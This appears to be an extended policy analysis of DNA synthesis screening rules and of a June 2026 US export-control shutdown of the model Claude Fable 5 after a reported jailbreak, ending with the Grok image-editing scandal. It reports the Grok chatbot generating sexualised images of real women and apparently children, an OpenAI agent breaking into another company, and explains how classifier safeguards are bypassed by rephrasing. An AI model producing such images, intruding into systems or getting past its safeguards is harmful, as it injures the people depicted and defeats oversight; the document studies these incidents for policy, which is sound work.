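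OSTP released the framework in April 2024 and narrowed it in September. The first version covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism. After scientists objected, the final version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Many genes in a dangerous virus or bacterium do nothing harmful on their own, so the narrower version was likely to produce fewer false positives.

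Verification was weaker, because providers had to declare that they complied but nobody checked. Biden's order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests. Neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The framework's purchasing rule was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to strengthen its enforcement. He also ordered officials to plan how to extend screening to research without federal funding. The 90 days passed with no new framework. Scientists were unsure which rules applied, and some thought even the voluntary 2023 guidance had lapsed. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed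 and it was still unclear whether a replacement existed.

An order meant to strengthen screening had therefore suspended the country's strongest screening rule. Many large providers kept screening, as they had before the rule. But a government that wants to tighten a safeguard would do better to keep the old version in force until the new one is ready.

### Tests of the system

In May 2024, while the policy was being rewritten, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that 36 of 38 providers had been willing to fill test orders that the researchers believed screening should have stopped. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the customers were genuine scientists at a well-known university and that its members had screened both the orders and the customers correctly.

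The dispute is partly about what screening is for. A result of 36 out of 38 is terrible if screening is meant to identify dangerous sequences, but supplying a real university laboratory may not be a failure if the aim is to keep those sequences from dangerous people. The test could not fully separate these two purposes. Interviews with 18 providers, published around the same time, support the milder criticism that companies took screening seriously but used different methods and thresholds because nobody had set a common standard.

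A second test, published in *Science* in October 2025, examined whether screening software would recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Microsoft led the study, and the team included scientists from IBBIS and two large DNA suppliers, Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience. Some tools originally missed many of the redesigned proteins. After an update that the team helped to develop, the tools missed about 3% of the designs the team judged most likely to work, according to Epstein and colleagues. The team did not make any of the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful.

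The team handled the finding much as security researchers handle a flaw in widely used software. They worked with the makers of the screening tools on a repair before publishing, so customers had it by the time they read about the problem. They also left the most sensitive data and code out of the paper. IBBIS holds this material, sorts it by potential danger, and releases it only to applicants whose identity and purpose it has checked. The music industry had threatened Edward Felten with legal action for describing weaknesses in its copy protection, whereas here the companies with the weakness helped to find it.

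Screening software is easy to update, unlike the copy protection on a DVD, but every provider has to install the update. Before November 2026, no federal agency checked whether they did.

### A bill, a letter and a national policy

Biden's order came before both tests, so they did not start the push for mandatory screening. Concern about AI and established companies' wish for common rules probably mattered more. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022.

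On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would require all companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers in the United States to screen orders and verify customers, whoever pays for the research. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of sequences of concern. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, another large biotechnology company, have supported legislation of this kind. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, as listed in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

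On 3 June 2026 the heads of leading AI companies joined biologists, biotechnology companies and former White House officials in an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter, and its full text appears in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but conceded that the evidence on what this means for present threats is "genuinely mixed". They said their case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI, because scientists and governments had recognised the risk for decades.

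The letter also asked for companies to keep records of orders and sequences. Investigators could then trace a threat that the first check had missed, and people may be less willing to place an order they know is traceable. Unlike a DVD lock, screening with these records is therefore useful even when it fails to stop an order.

The White House published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. The policy binds everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, including organisations that receive it through another grantee. They must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier has to:

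- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified,
- verify its customers,
- report flagged orders that it cannot resolve,
- keep records for at least eight years.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that has campaigned for screening since at least 2020, describes these terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* With limited exceptions, the policy also requires new benchtop synthesisers in laboratories to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised.

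Officials will phase in the requirements over 340 days, and they take full effect in October 2027. NIST will do most of the work, as it must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both the software and the suppliers. This replaces the system in which companies vouched for themselves. Reports of flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI.

Agencies enforce the policy through their grants. A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years without access to federal money, and one scientist's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also counts towards payment decisions under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

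The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories or companies. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many suppliers may screen every customer anyway, because running two systems would be awkward. But suppliers that screen still have to compete with any that don't, which is one reason large companies want a law covering the whole market. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the responsibilities fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI tools that design sequences.

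A future president could also revise or withdraw the policy, as Trump did with Biden's. Neither of the two bills had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends. NTI wants the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, to combine them into one law early in its term.

### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

In October 2024 the British government published voluntary guidance for providers and users of synthetic DNA, similar to the American guidance of 2023. Under it, providers verify every customer's identity and ask for updated details every 18 months, while users assess the risks of harmful sequences and keep records of them for at least three years. Unlike the United States, Britain has not tied its guidance to research funding.

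In December 2025, the European Commission went further and proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen, regardless of public funding. Member states would audit providers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. If that happens, the EU could have a rule for its whole market while the American rule still depends on who funds the customer.

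New Zealand included mandatory screening in a much larger bill on gene technology and left the details to regulators. By March 2026 the whole bill had stalled, including the screening requirement, mainly because the governing parties disagreed about its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

American purchasing conditions may affect foreign providers before these laws do. Large Chinese companies, including BGI, have joined the IGSC and declared that they screen. Mehta and Hopkins argue that such commercial pressure can spread screening without a treaty. This is plausible for companies that export to American laboratories, but much less so for a small provider with only local customers.

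### Whether the escalation was overreach

No attack with synthetic DNA is publicly known. The United States moved from voluntary guidance to penalties because of demonstrations, test orders and forecasts about AI, which makes the escalation harder to judge than the response to an actual disaster. How much harm it might prevent depends on how many people would try to misuse synthetic DNA if they could obtain it, and on how many of them could cause harm with it.

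Epstein and colleagues describe three views among specialists. Some consider the risk low and screening mostly for show, since federally funded laboratories already have safety committees and other oversight. Others value screening mainly because it protects the industry from liability and scandal. A third group fears that AI will help someone with modest skills start a pandemic. Sceptics of that fear have long pointed to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn in the laboratory and cannot easily write down. Turning DNA into a working virus is difficult, and a design from an AI system may not work at all.

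The tacit knowledge argument is weaker than it was ten years ago because AI systems can now answer detailed questions about laboratory problems. But an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work, and nobody has measured how much of an obstacle that remains. This uncertainty gives a government some reason to choose a measure that is fairly cheap and can be changed later. The November policy meets the second condition, since officials must review it at least every four years and a president can alter it at any time.

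The burden on companies and laboratories is less certain. Companies pay for software, expert reviewers and customer checks, and pass at least some of the cost on to laboratories. The rules require checks on shorter sequences than before. Shorter sequences are more likely to match something dangerous by chance, and every false positive delays a legitimate order. Laboratories must also make sure all their scientists buy from the right suppliers. Esvelt welcomes the policy but expects it to add enormously to the workload of university biosafety officers, according to a Chinese news article based on reporting by *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

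A large university can hire someone to manage compliance, but a small college may have one person who already handles every other safety rule. Gillum and Moritz, in *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, warn that the shift to controlling sequences could overburden smaller institutions and produce oversight that looks thorough on paper but adds little protection. If one scientist's mistake can also cost a whole university its funding, administrators have a strong reason to forbid anything doubtful, including research the policy allows. These severe penalties are the part of the policy most likely to become overreach, and agencies could avoid that by reserving them for deliberate or repeated violations.

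Much of the industry supports mandatory rules, which suggests that companies think they can afford to comply. But the largest companies are the most vocal, and they already have screening departments. Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge that a rule costing these companies little could keep smaller competitors out. They recommend more independent screening services and publicly available standards, so that a new company can buy good screening instead of building its own. The free tools should also help, provided that NIST verifies them.

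Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, has a broader concern that the 2026 policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when there are other ways to produce a dangerous pathogen. She still considers screening necessary, but describes it as one tool among many. According to 王, she wants more spending on vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for pandemics, whether natural or deliberate. In 2010 she called the voluntary guidance the right step and advised against stricter oversight, but in 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill, later withdrawn, that would have required the state to certify providers.

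Supporters of screening mostly accept that it is not enough, but argue that it is the most practical place to act because it works before anyone is ill and burdens most customers little. The open letter called it one of the "least disruptive biosecurity measures available". Supporters think other routes to a pathogen should be guarded too, and that their existence does not justify leaving DNA orders unscreened. Sentinel Bio's comparison of screening with 200 other chokepoints supports the case for it, but those were other physical controls, whereas Gronvall's preferred alternatives are medical and would also save lives in a natural outbreak.

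Screening and preparedness compete for policymakers' attention more than for money. Suppliers and their customers pay for most screening, while governments pay for most hospital readiness and vaccine research, so cancelling the November policy would free little money for vaccines. But ministers and legislators can consider only so many biosecurity proposals, and passing a screening law may make them feel they have dealt with the problem. If they then cut preparedness, the country would depend more heavily on a check that everyone involved describes as partial.

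By the standard used for copy protection and AI models, permission to sell DNA has not depended on screening. Governments allowed the trade for decades while some companies screened and others did not, and nobody proposed ending it after the 2024 test results. The release of AI models could still come to depend on screening if developers begin to cite it as a reason their models are safe to release.

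On present evidence, requiring federally funded laboratories to buy from verified suppliers is not overreach. Most large suppliers already screen, the narrower list of sequences should limit false positives, and testing the software corrects the main weakness of the 2024 framework. There is also a good case for a law covering the whole market. A law would be harder to correct, however, so it needs clearer limits on penalties and on what counts as a sequence of concern, to avoid the kind of problems caused by the careless definition in the 2004 smallpox law.

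A more immediate problem is that NIST may not have the money to do the work. Its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University who considers the policy real progress, doubts that the money is assured. If NIST has verified only a few screening tools by October 2027, laboratories will have to buy from very few suppliers, or agencies will have to delay the rule again.

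## The 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak

The rules on DNA screening tightened over two decades, while the US government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 about a day after hearing about a jailbreak. Officials used existing export powers rather than fining Anthropic or asking Congress for a law, and by that night nobody outside the company could use the model. Escalating by withdrawing access is fast and needs no new rule, but it affects every user at once.

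### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to defenders, through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use such models to find and repair flaws in their own software. The company thought then that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version, but it released one less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. The new model was no less capable than Mythos Preview, so the case for releasing it depended on the new safeguards.

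According to Anthropic's technical report on the models, Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers recognise such tasks and pass them to Opus 4.8. Without the classifiers, Fable 5 would be Mythos 5, so a general release depended on these safeguards.

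Anthropic protected Claude Fable 5 with several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers covered cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. Staff also reviewed past use for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal.

To make this last check possible, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including requests that arrive through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee viewed it. Many businesses dislike leaving copies of their work with a supplier, and Anthropic admitted that the policy had hurt it somewhat with customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when the company released Fable 5.1 in September, it offered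 businesses an alternative that it said could protect them as well as keeping no data would, while still letting it act against misuse.

Stored data helps mainly against attackers who need many attempts or who come back. It does little against someone who gets one useful answer and leaves, so the classifiers were the main protection against such attacks.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards, and found none. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and none worked. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS. At launch, Anthropic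 described AISI's result as progress towards a universal jailbreak, and said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

### The safety margin

Cybersecurity classifiers are hard to design because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. Both want to find flaws in software, whether to exploit them or fix them. A classifier that judges only the request will therefore block some defenders and allow some attackers, and its designers have to decide which error they prefer.

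Anthropic set the classifiers so that Fable 5 only answers requests that look clearly safe. This deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

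After the shutdown Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and should not stop. It has four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, which Fable 5 should never help with.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits or breaking into a system to test it. Security professionals do these things every day, but the classifiers cannot tell who has permission, so they should block them.
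- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other models and tools can already find. Anthropic wants to allow many of these but blocks a large share of them as part of the margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging or repairing a known flaw. The classifiers sometimes block these by mistake.

Because of the margin, someone can get past the safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. But doing so shows that the safeguard can be beaten, and the next person may go further and reach something that is dangerous. Much of the argument in June was about which of these two facts mattered more.

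There was disagreement about what counted as a jailbreak even before the argument began. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The hacker's claim was separate from the report that led to the shutdown.

### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

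The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

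Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. That week researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested the model and found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

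At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details.

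The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before offering either model abroad or to any foreign national inside the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the letter. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter also threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

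The letter named only foreigners, but it led to the complete withdrawal officials had asked for that morning. The letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

### What the government said

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's lead official on AI, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls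 once Anthropic repaired the flaw. Reece (2026) quotes him as calling what the administration asked for a "reasonable safety request" and saying that Anthropic's reaction was at odds with its image as a company devoted to safety.

Anthropic had called the bypass minor. Sacks replied that it was hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

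This position has some force because Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that models like the one underlying Fable 5 were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards. A credible report that the safeguards had failed was therefore a reason to pause and investigate. The security researcher Peter Girnus made the point more sharply, saying that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect that "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

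But officials gave different reasons for the controls. Sacks said they would end when Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, which might take a few weeks. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said nobody had raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. These problems need different solutions. A repaired classifier would not make government computers safer or keep out a spy using a partner's account.

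The jailbreak also does not easily explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 already had the cyber safeguards lifted, so they had nothing to bypass. Worries about foreign access would explain it better.

### What Anthropic said

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known software flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without a bypass. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding set a standard that, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

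Anthropic later reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Several outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders ask all the time. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter that more than 40 people had signed by the evening of 14 June, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports the letter's claim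 that people could get the same results from GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models. Stamos added that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was real, but only the Mythos models could turn that demonstration into a complete automated attack.

Anthropic's account is also incomplete, because its first statement did not mention the code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, so the bypass seems to have produced at least one answer of the kind the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic's description, "routine defensive cybersecurity work", is generous, even though a short demonstration is far from a working attack and the answer was freely available elsewhere.

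The comparison with other models shows that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless, but not that the classifiers would have stopped a harmful one. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find easy flaws but not the hard ones that only a Mythos-class model can find. A classifier often has to judge a request before anybody knows how hard the flaw will be, so if it let through the easy cases, it might have let through hard ones as well. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. A better test would have been to try the same bypass on much harder software and see whether the classifiers detected it.

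The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate, although both may be describing the same events. Sacks says Amodei could either fix the problem or withdraw the model. The company says it had 90 minutes. Nobody can train and test a new classifier in that time, so by that afternoon Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model, which it declined to do voluntarily.

### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

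It was also unclear what the government wanted in return for lifting the controls. In public, Sacks asked only that Anthropic fix the reported jailbreak. But according to press accounts from the following week, summarised by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on guardrails that could not be bypassed at all. Anthropic could fix the jailbreak with some work, but security researchers thought no company could build such guardrails.

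Their reasons come from how classifiers work. Developers train a classifier on many examples rather than writing a complete rule for what counts as a dangerous request, so it learns only an approximate boundary between what to allow and what to block. Better examples make the boundary more accurate, but users can phrase a request in endless ways, and some will always be misclassified. An attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through. According to CNAS, this weakness is fundamental to machine learning and affects every model.

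Defenders can still make bypasses rare and hard to find. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a test of its defences in which attackers spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, although they found narrower ones. A month later AISI developed a more powerful way of searching for jailbreaks, and in April it found a universal one for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The advantage shifts between attackers and defenders, so a good test result can go out of date within weeks.

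The most reliable way to prevent misuse is to block a whole subject, as Anthropic nearly did with biology and chemistry. A total block on cybersecurity would deny the model to people who repair software, and it would still depend on a classifier to recognise every request on the subject.

An impossible standard can also discourage people from looking for failures. Developers find most jailbreaks by paying people to search for them. If any confirmed bypass can take a product off the market, a company has a reason to search less thoroughly, and an outside tester has to consider that a routine report may shut down a service their own employer uses. Some Amazon employees soon joked that their company had "snitched", and others regretted never having had a chance to try Fable 5.

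### Who should have to prove what

Some people who care about AI safety disliked how the government acted but agreed with it about the burden of proof. They thought the developer should have to show that a bypass is harmless, rather than the government having to show that it is dangerous, because the developer chose to release a model that it believes would be dangerous without safeguards, knows the system best, and earns the money. In their view, when somebody shows that a safeguard has failed, the developer should restrict the model until it has shown that the failure is harmless.

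They also doubted that the pre-launch tests had proved enough. Testers had concentrated on universal jailbreaks, but an attacker may not need one. An attacker with a particular target could use a narrow jailbreak that works for that target, then switch to another when the first stops working. Testing the classifiers alone cannot show whether monitoring would catch the attacker in time, because that depends on all the layers together.

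This is a reasonable position, and other industries with dangerous products work in much the same way. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe, and it knows which trials it has to run. But a burden of proof is fair only if there is a known standard and someone competent to judge the evidence. In June 2026 no such standard existed for jailbreaks, and Anthropic had an afternoon to answer a concern that officials had not put in writing.

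Anthropic said in its statement on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company objected that this order had followed no such process. CNAS reached a similar conclusion. It proposed that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, run a permanent system for reproducing reported jailbreaks, trying them on other companies' models and rating the danger.

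### How the dispute ended

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Talks ended on Tuesday without agreement, but by Thursday Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5. This makes sense if officials trusted those particular users, since identity checks then served the purpose that classifiers serve for the public. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

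Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also produced more false positives during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

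If CAISI also thought this of the old safeguards, the government's own experts rated them much more highly than the order implied. But only Anthropic's summary of their view is public, and the company had a strong incentive to quote the most favorable part. The 99% figure also applies to only one technique. It is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against the next one, so the government cannot have received the guarantee it had reportedly demanded.

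It did receive several promises about the future. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will:

- give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, with staff to help them run tests before a broad release,
- tell the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response,
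- provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research on AI security.

Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating jailbreak severity. Officials had more to gain from these promises than from the classifier, which the company could have built anyway. The early access gives the government a chance to find the next bypass before the public can use the model.

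### Whether the shutdown was overreach

On the published evidence, the bypass gave people almost nothing they could not already get. Anthropic, Moussouris and the signatories of the letter all say so. These sources are not entirely independent, because Moussouris saw the report through Anthropic. Security professionals are also among the people whom strict classifiers annoy most. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the dispute for *The Wall Street Journal*, told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that many experts who had seen the report considered the response an overreaction. It is still unclear whether the same method would have worked on more dangerous requests.

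The shutdown did a lot of harm, mostly to people who had done nothing wrong. Users lost the model for almost three weeks. Businesses that had built it into their software had to find and replace every call to it. Vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 while they were using it to repair important software, and those outside the United States waited longest to get it back. The order treated British and Japanese users the same as Chinese ones. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, thought it would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China.

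The shutdown could prevent only attacks that needed Fable 5. An attacker who wanted the results in Amazon's report could have obtained them from GPT-5.5 that same evening. If the bypass enabled more than anyone demonstrated, closing it quickly may have prevented serious harm, and the few weeks also gave the government time to protect its own systems. Nobody has published evidence either way.

The order's strongest point is that officials could undo it. They lifted it after 18 days, and it left behind no statute or new agency. That makes it easier to defend, provided officials used the time to find out how serious the bypass was. The most useful check was to test whether other public models would produce the same results. This should have taken days at most, and CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, could have done it.

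CNAS lists several milder options that come before cutting off the public, including fixing the specific jailbreak and limiting access to users with verified identities. The government could also have asked Anthropic to send nearly all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 for a week or two, as the company was already doing with biology requests. Some cybersecurity requests would still have reached Fable 5, but users such as novelists and accountants could have kept using it.

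A pause of a few days while experts examined the report would have been defensible. Keeping both models from everyone for at least two weeks, including the vetted users of a version that nobody had needed to jailbreak, was probably overreach. The law may not have supported it either. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground".

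### The executive order and the delay to GPT-5.6

The shutdown was more surprising because the president had just chosen a different policy. On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the published text of the order, says in its opening section that the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the order told federal agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a frontier model. Companies could give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before its wider release. Alston & Bird, another law firm, emphasises that the order also disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements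 for AI models.

The Commerce Department then required a licence for two models from one company. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person familiar with the matter told Axios. An administration official said that other companies' models were not a threat because none had reached the level of Mythos, but that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration.

OpenAI's next model came up for release within two weeks. On 25 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that GPT-5.6 would at first go only to a small group of partners. Two White House offices had asked for this so that the government could test the model's security before a wider release, and officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The release was to start with 20 partners. Altman wrote that OpenAI had told the government this was "not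 our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had called Altman to warn against releasing the model without approval. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI did agree to a request, but two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor that turned one down.

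CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had the government's approval, and the model went on general release on 9 July. A White House official objected to the word "approval", saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the companies.

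The officials said they were holding back GPT-5.6 to test it, and they did not point to any bypass of its safeguards. A failure at one company had thus helped bring closer supervision to another, though it was not the only cause, because OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before the Fable 5 shutdown. The delay was also much less disruptive than the shutdown. It lasted about two weeks, and nobody lost a product they were already using. If the government is going to test such models at all, it is better to do so before release, as it did here, than after.

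Anthropic divided its next release as before. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 available to everyone, with improved safeguards, and offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. Anthropic's technical report says the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A company can honestly make that claim, which is more modest than saying that nobody can bypass the safeguards.

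The June order still lets a developer release a model without showing it to the government first. But it did not protect Anthropic from the export controls that followed ten days later, and the promise that testing is voluntary means less when officials can withdraw a released model by letter.

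## Other AI safeguard failures and the responses to them

Other AI safeguards failed within months of the Fable 5 shutdown, and governments responded more slowly and in very different ways. The European Union banned a whole type of product after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of strangers. Federal agencies published voluntary advice and California sued after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. A senator promised hearings after four popular chatbots gave government testers plans for attacks.

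### Grok and the ban on "nudification" apps

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy to use Grok, a chatbot from X's parent company, xAI, to edit any picture posted on the site. Within days people were using it to make sexualised versions of ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes of children, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

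xAI's own rules prohibited pornographic images of real people. The company relied on Grok and its filters to enforce them, but it had also promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors, and many of the requests that worked were quite plain. Users hardly needed to bypass anything.

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. A few days later it said that Grok would no longer make such edits. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one on 14 January, and the European Commission did so on 26 January.

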